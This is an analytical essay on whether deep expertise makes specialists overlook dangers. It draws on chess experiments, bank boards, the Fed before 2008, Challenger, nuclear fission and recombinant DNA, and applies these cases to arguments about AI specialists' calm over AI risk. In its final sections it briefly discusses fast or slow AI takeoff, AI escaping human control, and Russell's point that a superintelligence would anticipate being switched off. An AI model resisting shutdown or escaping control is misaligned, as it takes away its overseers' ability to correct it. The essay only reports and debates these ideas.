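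The sudden change did not hurt specialists most, as it should have if deep knowledge mainly made people rigid. This fits Dane's expectation about changing environments, though Teodoridis and her colleagues explain it by what specialists could understand rather than by how flexibly they thought. Since AI changes very quickly, both arguments suggest that AI specialists should be less rigid than experts in a field that changes slowly. However, the Soviet results were still mathematics, and specialists may do less well when a change raises questions from outside their field.

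### Outsiders in science

Some of the strongest evidence for outsiders comes from contests in which companies post research problems for anyone to solve. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 such problems from the laboratories of large companies. The problems attracted more than 12,000 scientists, and the judges did not know who had submitted each solution. Solvers were more likely to win the farther their field was from that of the problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to the different perspectives and rules of thumb that outsiders bring from their own fields.

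Two kinds of selection limit what this shows about experts. A company is most likely to post a problem after its own specialists have failed to solve it, so many problems that specialists find easy never reach the contest. Solvers also choose which problems to attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 outsiders read a set of problems, ten submit solutions and two win, while 50 insiders read them, 40 submit and four win. Among those who submitted, 20 percent of outsiders and 10 percent of insiders won. Among all who read the problems, 0.2 percent of outsiders and 8 percent of insiders won. A company with a hard problem should still invite outsiders, because it needs only one good answer, but their success rate in the contest does not show that a typical outsider knows better than a typical insider.

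The winners were also trained scientists who brought knowledge from another discipline. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, concludes from three other papers that the most useful knowledge tends to be different from what a person already knows but close to it, so the most distant outsider isn't always the most helpful.

Outsiders may also struggle to enter a field at all. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a field of the life sciences when one of its leading scientists dies early. It uses early deaths because their timing has little to do with how promising the field is. After the death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published markedly more. The newcomers' articles drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be among the most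 cited.

In a working paper on 452 such deaths, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that articles by non-collaborators increased by 8.6 percent on average, a modest change. Highly cited articles are influential but not necessarily right. The study also provides little evidence about whether the stars themselves were rigid. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader, and the working paper describes intellectual, social and resource barriers to entry. Even a completely open-minded leader could deter younger scientists if they expected the leader's friends to reject their papers. The finding is therefore better evidence about who gets heard in a field than about whether its experts can see new ideas.

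Experts control entry partly by judging proposals. In *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment in a university's research grant competition, randomly assigning proposals to evaluators to produce 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones. Because assignment was random, these results can't be explained by harsh evaluators choosing the proposals they wanted to attack.

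The penalty for novelty supports the idea that experts undervalue unfamiliar ideas. The lower scores near an evaluator's own field are harder to interpret. Experts may see real flaws there that others miss, or they may hold familiar work to an unfairly high standard. To find out which, someone would have to fund the low-scoring proposals as well and see how they turned out. Either way, these experts were not complacent about their own field, since they judged work in it more harshly than work in other fields.

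### From missed solutions to missed dangers

These studies measured whether people found, published or approved of good ideas, not whether specialists noticed dangers. A chess player who settles for the smothered mate still wins the game and so has little reason to keep looking, but someone who settles for an unsafe design may do serious harm.

In three of the chess problems in Sheridan and Reingold's experiment, the familiar move was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position. None of the 17 experts chose it, and most of the novices avoided it too. Both groups gradually looked away from the part of the board involved in that move. People who stay with a familiar method when it is merely second best may therefore abandon it when it is harmful.

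In chess, however, a player can discover a blunder by thinking a few moves ahead, and the rules define exactly which moves the opponent can make. Many real hazards appear only after years, or through a combination of events nobody has tested. The chess result suggests that experts will notice a danger they can check for themselves, but it gives much less reason to expect them to notice one their usual checks do not cover.

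Two examples from work with real hazards are less reassuring. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which expert firefighters predicted how a bushfire would spread. The firefighters made opposite predictions depending on the context in which they met the problem, although the most senior expert resolved the contradiction. Bilalić and McLeod report that radiologists who find one abnormality on a chest X-ray often miss another that they would see at once if it were the only one. They believe the Einstellung effect causes such errors, as well as many biases of jurors and scientists. They may be right, but nobody has traced those errors to the mechanism that the camera recorded in a few chess players. Field studies are needed to find out how often experts overlook danger at work, for instance on the board of a bank.

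For the argument about AI, the most important comparison is between experts and outsiders facing the same question. The chess experiments mostly compared experts who had a familiar solution available with the same experts, or weaker players, who did not. Strong players with the familiar solution available often did no better than weaker players without it, and sometimes did worse. But this doesn't show that the weaker players would have done better with the same distraction. On one easier problem, where both groups had the familiar move available, all the experts found the best move, and fewer than half of the average players did.

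An expert with a blind spot can therefore still be a better judge than an outsider. In these studies, experience made people do worse than others on the same task only when a rule they had just practiced stopped working, as with the water jars, or when the task was related to their expertise but outside it, as with the bartenders and the baseball fans. Whether AI specialists are in a similar position depends on how much of the danger from AI is a question within their field. They directly study how AI systems learn and behave, but the danger also depends on how companies, governments and criminals will use those systems, and there technical knowledge may be of little help or even misleading.

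## Field studies of experts and overlooked dangers

Researchers have also studied experts whose oversights led to financial losses or deaths, including bank directors, central bankers and rocket engineers. These studies support the idea that shared expertise can make a danger look normal. In the best-documented cases, though, other experts saw the danger in time and warned about it.

### Banks and hospitals

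The most direct statistical evidence that experts can make an organization less safe comes from small American banks. In *When experts become liabilities* (2016), Almandoz and Tilcsik followed 1,307 of these banks from 1996 to 2012, a period with two recessions. They counted directors as domain experts if their main career had been in banking, and compared the share of experts on each bank's board with its chances of failing. They also drew on interviews with 73 chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants.

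Across all the banks, the share of bankers on the board was not clearly related to survival. But among banks that faced high uncertainty, those with more bankers on the board were more likely to fail. Almandoz and Tilcsik looked for uncertainty in banks whose assets were growing fast, that lent in unusual markets to very varied clients, or that faced intense local competition. IESE Insight's *Listen to the non-experts* gives real estate and construction loans as examples of the risky lending.

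The two researchers report the direction of this effect in an article for LSE Business Review, but not its size. The size matters because bank failures are rare. About 465 insured American banks failed from 2008 through 2012, or roughly 5 percent of those open when the crisis began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board full of bankers raises a fast-growing bank's risk of failure from 5 to 10 percent. The risk would double, but nine in ten such banks would still survive, so nobody could detect the effect from a handful of cases.

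Almandoz and Tilcsik propose three causes. The first is cognitive entrenchment. Dane hypothesized that expertise makes thinking rigid, and Almandoz and Tilcsik expect this to be worse when experts sit together. The second is overconfidence. One chief executive said that bankers on a board tend to "reach for loans a little bit more", and an expert director believed that "almost every deal is doable". The third is deference, since directors from other professions may not challenge colleagues with long careers in banking.

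Of the three causes, only entrenchment is a failure to notice the risk. An overconfident banker may know that a loan is risky but expect to manage it, and a deferential lawyer may have doubts but keep quiet. The evidence for all three causes comes from interviews and earlier research, because data on directors' careers cannot show what happened in the boardroom.

The relationship may also have a different cause. An owner with an appetite for risk might both recruit bankers and push for risky loans, in which case the bank could have failed with any board. Almandoz and Tilcsik adjusted for the mix of professions on each board and for how likely each bank was to have many bankers on it. But they could adjust only for what they could record, which probably didn't include the owner's appetite for risk. Boards also help decide how fast a bank grows and whom it lends to, so they partly chose the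 uncertainty their banks faced.

Most of the boards in the study had about ten directors, at least two of them bankers, so the study mainly compares boards with some bankers to boards with many. It doesn't show that a board without bankers would be safer. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) raise the opposite worry in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* They cite a journalist's account of Credit Suisse, which made the head of the drug company Roche its vice chairman in 2015 and suffered a liquidity crisis in 2023. That is a single anecdote, and there is little systematic evidence on the question. *Boards of Banks* (2026) observes that calls to regulate bank boards after the 2007–09 crisis rested mostly on circumstantial and anecdotal evidence.

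Directors of failing banks could usually have seen some warning. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) studied most American commercial banks from 1863 through 2024 and found that simple figures from public accounts predict failure well. Failing banks had rising losses, weakening solvency and a growing dependence on expensive funding. Many boards probably had these figures, although their banks may already have made the bad loans by then. Boards also had little time for discussion. In *Inside the Boardroom*, Bennett, Puri and Soto (2024) examined minutes from failed community banks and found that boards met monthly for about two hours.

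National cardiology conferences take some cardiologists away from hospitals for reasons unrelated to the patients, so researchers can compare outcomes when fewer experts are present. European CEO's *Why expertise can lead to bad decision-making* describes 2015 research by Anupam Jena and colleagues, which found that cardiac patients were less likely to die if they entered a hospital during one of these conferences. They reported that at teaching hospitals, 17.5 percent of high-risk heart failure patients admitted during conferences died within 30 days, compared with 24.8 percent at other times. One possible reason is that experienced cardiologists use intensive procedures too readily. But hospitals still had cardiologists during the conferences, though fewer and perhaps different ones, so this is not evidence that non-experts would have treated the patients better.

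### The Federal Reserve before 2008

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings about five years later, so researchers can study what its experts said before the 2008 financial crisis without relying on anyone's memory. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, used the transcripts to explain why the committee was so slow to recognize the danger.

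An earlier working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, uses topic modeling to analyze the committee's meetings from 2000 to 2008. In this method, a computer program finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each meeting belongs to each group. Macroeconomics was the dominant topic throughout the period. The committee discussed the separate parts of the coming crisis but never connected them.

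Mortgage defaults affected the whole economy through lenders. When borrowers stopped paying, securities made from their mortgages lost value. Banks and other firms that held or guaranteed those securities then had trouble borrowing and cut their lending. Macroeconomics describes the economy through totals such as output, employment and inflation, and the standard models of the time included little about lenders. Someone using them could see house prices falling and expect only a modest drop in spending.

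Fligstein and colleagues also found that committee members tended to interpret uncomfortable facts positively and to treat anomalies as normal. In March 2007, for example, the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, assured Congress that fixed-rate mortgages and mortgages to borrowers with good credit were still performing well. He described those loans accurately but wrongly concluded that trouble with riskier mortgages would not spread to the wider economy. Perkin-Elmer's engineers had likewise misjudged the combination even though they were right about each part.

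The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee met on September 16, 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. It showed little recognition that a meltdown had begun and left its interest rate unchanged. This is good evidence that a group of highly trained people can have the facts and fail to connect them, but weaker evidence that their training was the cause, because no committee with different training faced the same decisions.

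The economist Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, counts five people at the Fed committee's 2008 meetings who broadly understood the situation. One was William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's markets group and had come from Goldman Sachs. Another was Janet Yellen, a macroeconomist, so macroeconomic training did not prevent everyone who had it from seeing the danger.

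The Fed had also paid little public attention to threats to the financial system as a whole. Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *What Were They Thinking?*, examined its record before the crisis. They report in a VoxEU column that only 12 of the 14,253 documents it published between 1998 and 2008 mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 led the New York Fed to organize a rescue. Public documents may understate how much the staff discussed such threats in private.

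### Rajan's warning

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan described a large part of the danger to central bankers at the Fed's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Rajan, a finance professor who was then research director of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper on whether financial development had made the world riskier. The symposium honored Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as the Fed's chairman. According to a summary by George Kahn of the Kansas City Fed, participants were "universal in their praise" for Greenspan.

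Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, argues that the way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take risks, because they earned much more when their returns were high and lost relatively little when their returns were low. Investors also judged managers against one another, which encouraged them to take risks that investors were unlikely to notice. The easiest to hide are "tail" risks, which produce good returns most of the time and occasionally cause a severe loss.

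Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager sells guarantees against a borrower's default. The guarantees bring in $3 million a year and cost $100 million if the borrower defaults, and the chance of default is 4 percent each year. On average the guarantees lose $1 million a year, but the manager has a 66 percent chance (0.96^10) of going ten years without a default and looking skilled throughout.

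Rajan added that managers feel safer when their competitors take the same risk, and that low interest rates encourage them all to seek higher returns. Banks could sell many of the loans they made, but they kept some of the riskiest parts and needed active markets to protect themselves. They had supplied cash to others in the 1998 crisis, but might therefore be unable to do so in another. He thought the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" had grown, though it was still small. He suggested requiring managers to keep perhaps 10 percent of their pay invested in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

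Donald Kohn, a member of the Fed's board, replied the same day. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), he argued that new financial products had spread risk and made the system more resilient. Output and inflation had varied much less over the previous twenty years, and lending had continued through the stock market losses and defaults of 2001–03. He also expected the institutions that employed asset managers to restrain them in order to stay in business. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite".

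Kohn had real evidence, but a period usually looks calm whether or not tail risks are building up. Rajan had already warned in his talk that an absence of volatility doesn't imply an absence of risk. His own forecast was also imperfect, because he gave no date and many of the largest losses in 2008 were on mortgage securities that banks had considered the safest, rather than on the risky portions he emphasized.

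Senior Fed officials heard the warning and disagreed with it. Rajan thanked Kohn, among others, in the full paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), published that November.

INET's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* notes that many influential macroeconomists predicted a crisis before 2008. They mostly expected America's large foreign borrowing to end in a collapse of the dollar, which did not happen, and their warnings drew attention away from the banks. Rajan's warning, like Kodak's 1978 forecast, stands out now because it came true, but in 2005 an official would have had to pick it out from several plausible alternatives.

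### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after takeoff, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA managers had largely followed safety rules, though she had expected to find them breaking the rules to keep to a schedule. She attributed the decision to the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from what is safe because it doesn't immediately cause a disaster.

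The process began with the second shuttle flight, in 1981, when hot gas eroded an O-ring, which the design assumed would not happen. Engineers ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and noted that a second ring sat behind it. They classified the erosion as an acceptable risk. When it happened again, it looked familiar because they could compare it with the earlier damage and their calculations. By 1985 they were finding damage on most flights. The people who accepted it knew more about the joint than anyone else, and they had data and a technical argument at each step.

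In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a failure of the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the evening of January 27, 1986, with an overnight low in the 20s Fahrenheit forecast, he and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued on a conference call with NASA that cold made the rings too stiff to seal. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch.

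NASA's managers challenged the evidence because one of the damaged rings came from a launch at 75 degrees. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and the company recommended launching.

The engineers were right but presented their case badly. They compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, and those flights showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights. Rings were damaged on all four launches at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 launches at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about one in 300. Leaving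 out the undamaged flights was the same mistake a business writer makes by studying only companies that failed.

Vaughan and the commission differ on the cause. The commission blamed incentives, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to satisfy a major customer. Vaughan put more weight on a shared culture in which engineers were expected to support objections with numbers. Boisjoly had seen unusually black soot behind the seals after the coldest earlier launch, but he had no measurement based on it that would persuade NASA. The two explanations could both be true, since a manager can more easily side with a customer when the objection looks weak. Neither fits the idea that the specialists failed to see the danger, although their earlier acceptance of erosion had made it harder for them to argue that the joint was now unsafe.

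### Nuclear physics

People who write about the dangers of AI often cite a remark by Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. In a speech on September 11, 1933, he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods of the time, which involved firing charged particles at atoms. So few of the particles hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they released.

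Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper and soon thought of another way. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, have no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them. If a nucleus released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the number of reactions would double at each step. Eighty doublings would produce about 10^24 reactions, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium.

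Szilard applied for patents on the idea in 1934 and assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not yet know which element would work, and the ones he tried first didn't. Rutherford may have been less dismissive in private. The historian John Jenkin pointed out in 2011 that Rutherford had reportedly advised a senior British defense official to keep an eye on nuclear energy.

Physicists nearly discovered nuclear fission in 1934. Enrico Fermi, working in Rome, bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought he had made new, heavier elements. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, suggested that the nucleus might instead have broken into large pieces. Physicists ignored her, and she did not test the idea herself. Two other chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found the pieces in December 1938. This is one of the better examples of people from a neighboring field noticing what specialists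 had overlooked, although physicists did most of the explaining.

Szilard, by then in New York, saw at once that uranium might sustain his chain reaction, and he wanted physicists to keep their results secret from Germany. Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that the physicist Isidor Rabi took this concern to Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it.

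Fermi's doubts were therefore more about what to do than about what was possible. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. An expert can report a low probability honestly and still mislead listeners who hear only the word "remote".

Fermi also changed his mind quickly. By March 1939, experiments by Fermi and Szilard had shown that splitting uranium released about two neutrons for each one absorbed. Fermi later led the team, including Szilard, that produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. A tabletop experiment could settle their disagreement in weeks, but the only way to test Rajan's argument was to wait for a crisis.

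### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists warned of risks in their own field before anyone had been hurt. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher teaching there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg resisted at first, then consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

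By 1973 other scientists had found an easier way to combine DNA from different species. Biologists at a conference that summer voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* in which they asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

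About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They matched precautions to the estimated hazard of each experiment. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976.

Berg's group included people who used these techniques, so the pause delayed their own research. Their letter is the clearest counterexample to the idea that specialists will not see or admit the dangers of their work. Critics have noted that the organizers kept biological weapons and broader ethical questions off the agenda, and that biologists had a reason to regulate themselves before Congress did. Neither criticism is evidence that the biologists took the hazard they did discuss too lightly.

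The molecular biologists may have overestimated the risk because they were judging a question outside their expertise. Predicting whether an altered bacterium could start an epidemic requires knowledge of infectious disease, which most of them did not have. Specialists in that subject met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. The National Institutes of Health later relaxed its rules.

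### Who gave the warnings

| Danger | Who warned | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | Rajan | Finance economist addressing central bankers | They listened and disagreed |
| O-ring failure | Boisjoly and Thompson | Engineers who worked on the joint | Managers overruled them |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Szilard | Physicist new to nuclear research | Fermi doubted the risk, then helped test it |
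| Recombinant DNA | Pollack, then Berg's committee | Cancer researcher, then users of the method | Scientists paused and wrote rules |

Everyone in the table knew something about the subject. Szilard and Pollack came from nearby specialties, and Rajan knew banking better than most of the macroeconomists he was addressing. People in that position may know enough to understand a danger without having spent years learning to treat it as normal. But Boisjoly and Thompson had no such distance from their subjects, so it can't be a requirement for seeing a danger.

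These cases refute the claim that deep knowledge of a field prevents people from seeing its dangers. They don't show, however, that insiders are more likely than outsiders to notice danger. An outsider could hardly have warned about soot behind a seal that only a few engineers had examined. There is also no comparable record of the specialists and outsiders who raised false alarms, or of the specialists who had private doubts and never voiced them.

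In the financial and shuttle cases, the people who rejected the warnings were mostly experts too. Kohn had spent decades at the Fed, and Lund was an engineer. Someone who asked a few economists at random in Jackson Hole in 2005 about the danger would probably have been reassured, even though the program included one of the best analyses of it.

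## How the pattern is used to argue about AI specialists

Tomasik's chart, which prompted Yampolskiy's remark about Uber drivers, compares 23 people who had discussed the future of AI. It plots a rough estimate of how many years each had worked on commercial software by 2014 against the kind of "takeoff" each expected. A hard takeoff is a very fast move from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and a soft takeoff is gradual enough to leave people time to respond.

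People with long software careers mostly expected a soft takeoff. Dean Horak, with 37 years of experience, thought AI would gradually become part of people's lives, and Matt Mahoney, with 30, thought automating all paid work would take decades of global effort. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a rapid takeoff more likely and had less software experience. Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), seems never to have worked on large commercial software, and Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had spent about two years on a commodities-trading program. But Richard Loosemore, who had written software professionally for 32 years, expected a rapid takeoff, and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, thought a sudden jump very unlikely.

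On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik warns readers not to trust the chart much. He made it in a few hours from people whose views he happened to know, and some of the positions are guesses. For example, he assumed that Elon Musk expected a hard takeoff because Musk predicted human-level AI within a few years and was very worried about what would follow. Tomasik also notes that the people expecting a hard takeoff were generally younger, so the chart can't separate the effect of experience from that of age.

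The chart doesn't measure worry, either. Tomasik points out that AI could also escape human control during a soft takeoff, so a veteran programmer could expect one and still be alarmed. A long career in commercial software also doesn't make someone an AI specialist. The chart fits equally well with Yampolskiy's explanation that the veterans were too close to their subject and with the possibility that building software taught them how slowly complicated systems improve.

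### Drivers and accountants since then

Driverless taxis have become a real business since Yampolskiy made his remark. By September 2026, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, served 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). State regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week.

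Drivers may already be losing work. Quartz reports that Gridwise, which tracks their earnings, studied five metropolitan areas with robotaxis and found that drivers were completing 5.3 percent fewer trips per hour by the end of 2025. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes a later Gridwise analysis in which Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. However, Gridwise warns in *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* that its comparison of cities can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market changes.

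Waymo's share of national ride-hailing is still small. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that a million Waymo rides a week would be 1.2 percent of American ride-hailing, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Jefferies Tells Investors*. On that estimate, Waymo's California rides make up about 0.4 percent. Even in Los Angeles County, a 2026 USC Schaeffer Center survey of 1,280 residents found that only a small minority used driverless taxis.

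Drivers now see robotaxis as a threat. Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026) describes a demonstration by Uber and Lyft drivers in San Francisco in January 2026. In Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026), a drivers' union asks city and state lawmakers to curb the expansion of robotaxis. An academic interviewed for WTOP's *How much do Uber and Lyft drivers need to fear robotaxis* (2026) thinks it would be extremely difficult for a robotaxi company to put Uber or Lyft out of business. But Uber could survive by replacing its drivers, and it has already unveiled its own robotaxi.

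A driver who told Yampolskiy "no" therefore had several years in which not worrying was reasonable, and many people drive for Uber for less time than that. Other drivers had no idea what he was talking about, but nothing suggests that their skill at driving kept them uninformed. Nobody can tell whether drivers were unusually unaware without asking passengers the same question.

Yampolskiy's other example has gone the opposite way so far. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single party can secretly alter it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can make payments automatically when certain conditions hold. In theory, the two could take over some of the checking that accountants do. But a blockchain shows only that someone recorded a transaction, not whether the goods arrived or what a building is worth. Several large projects have failed.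 In November 2022, the Australian Securities Exchange abandoned its plan for a blockchain-based settlement system and wrote off about A$250 million. Accountants may yet lose work to other software, but there is little sign that blockchain has replaced many of them. Anyone who took their blank stares as a sign of danger would have been misled, even though the stares may have come from ignorance rather than good judgment.

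### How much a specialist's calm is worth

Suppose someone who has not yet asked a specialist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI poses a grave danger. Suppose also that a specialist would be unworried 40 percent of the time if the danger were real and 80 percent of the time if it were not. These numbers are invented. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 200, and the specialist would be unworried in 80 of those. In the other 800, the specialist would be unworried in 640. The danger would therefore be real in 80 of the 720 cases where the specialist is unworried, or about 11 percent.

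If expertise blinds a specialist to a danger completely, the specialist is equally likely to be calm whether or not the danger is real. That calm is then no evidence for or against the danger, so the chance of danger stays at 20 percent.

The table applies the same calculation to a specialist who is reluctant to admit being worried and to an AI safety researcher who chose the job because they were worried.

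| Person asked | Calm if danger is real | Calm if it is not | Chance of danger if person is calm | Chance of danger if person is worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed specialist | 40% | 80% | 11% | 43% |
| Completely blind specialist | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Specialist reluctant to admit worry | 70% | 95% | 16% | 60% |
| Researcher who joined because of worry | 5% | 10% | 11% | 21% |

Anyone who counts a specialist's worry as evidence of danger has to count a specialist's calm as at least slight evidence of safety, because the probabilities of danger after each must average out to the original 20 percent. The informed specialist is calm 72 percent of the time, which lowers the probability of danger to 11 percent, and worried 28 percent of the time, which raises it to 43 percent (0.72 × 11 + 0.28 × 43 ≈ 20).

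Calm can still be dangerous, because developers who aren't worried may take fewer precautions. If they do, the profession's calm is a reason for concern, whether or not it comes from expertise.

The number of calm specialists matters less than it seems. If ten informed specialists were all calm and had reached that view independently, the chance of danger would fall from 20 percent to about 0.02 percent. But specialists share teachers, conferences and employers, and if they also share a blind spot, the tenth calm specialist adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

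Even the informed specialist leaves an 11 percent chance of danger, slightly more than the ten percent that Fermi called remote. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) argues that the greater the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously. By that standard, 11 percent is high enough to justify precautions, and whether specialists are blind matters more for how much to spend on them than for whether to take any. However, *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concedes that a sufficiently remote possibility isn't worth thinking about.

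### Explanations of why specialists are calm

Yampolskiy later made a different case against relying on AI specialists, arguing in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts" because knowing how to build AI is not the same as knowing how to make it safe. An expert on cement, for instance, doesn't necessarily know where a building needs emergency exits.

On this view, an expert in the wrong field is too far from the question, and the remedy is a better expert. That is nearly the reverse of the claim that specialists are too close to see the big picture. Yampolskiy complains in the same paper that the public listens to web developers and psychologists about AI safety, though it would want oncologists' opinions about cancer. The experiments with bartenders and the biologists' fears about recombinant DNA also suggest that experts can be wrong about questions close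 to their own field. But the biologists probably overestimated the danger, so knowing that an expert is in the wrong field doesn't tell us whether they are overestimating or underestimating a risk.

It is also hard to say who the right experts are. Yampolskiy thinks an intelligent person can hardly read the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. If people count as informed only when they are convinced, there can be no informed skeptics. Yet safety researchers disagree about the risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey of skeptics' arguments, cites Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who in 2019 put the chance that things would go well by default at about 90 percent.

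Some skeptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried. Yampolskiy replies that this misstates the researchers' views and is irrelevant anyway, because 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it did. Expert belief doesn't make a claim true, but someone who couldn't do the sum would still be wise to ask a mathematician. Yampolskiy himself cites open letters signed by thousands of practitioners as evidence of a consensus that AI risk is important, and if those signatures count as evidence, the opinions of unworried practitioners do too.

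His other main argument is that AI researchers have a conflict of interest. Their careers, funding and stock options depend on developing AI without obstruction, so they have reason to dismiss any danger that might lead to regulation. He compares them to tobacco and oil companies, which denied the harm their products did. But he says the oil companies knew about the harm, so he is comparing researchers to people who see a danger and deny it.

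When a conflict of interest makes specialists reluctant to admit being worried, any worry they do express is stronger evidence of danger, even though their calm means less. Yampolskiy doesn't spell out this effect. In the table's example, a reluctant specialist who expresses worry raises the chance of danger to 60 percent, compared with 43 percent for one who speaks freely.

A former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing the downsides. But AI companies don't always have an incentive to play down risks. The same article describes company leaders who warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the people to prevent it. In their 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that they can't in good faith say whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive.

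Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, attributes his colleagues' calm to group loyalty. His 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* describes "various forms of denial". Some researchers argued that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Others said that people could always switch a dangerous machine off, to which Russell replies that a superintelligent one would have anticipated this. A report by prominent researchers stated, without argument, that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell suspects they were defending their field against what they saw as an attack.

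Russell mostly answers these arguments directly, which is more useful than explaining why people make them. Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it. This reply is equally good whether or not Ng was biased. Russell's explanation of why researchers make such arguments is weaker, because he chose the bad arguments from dozens he had read or heard, and any large profession produces some bad ones.

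Experts who think superintelligence is far off can also seem to think it is not dangerous. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future and concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objects that by this logic people should also ignore the worst risks of climate change.

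In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that researchers judge how far off human-level AI is by how hard their present work feels. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because companies don't pay experts large salaries for easy tasks. Meanwhile the tools improve, so a graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do about five years earlier.

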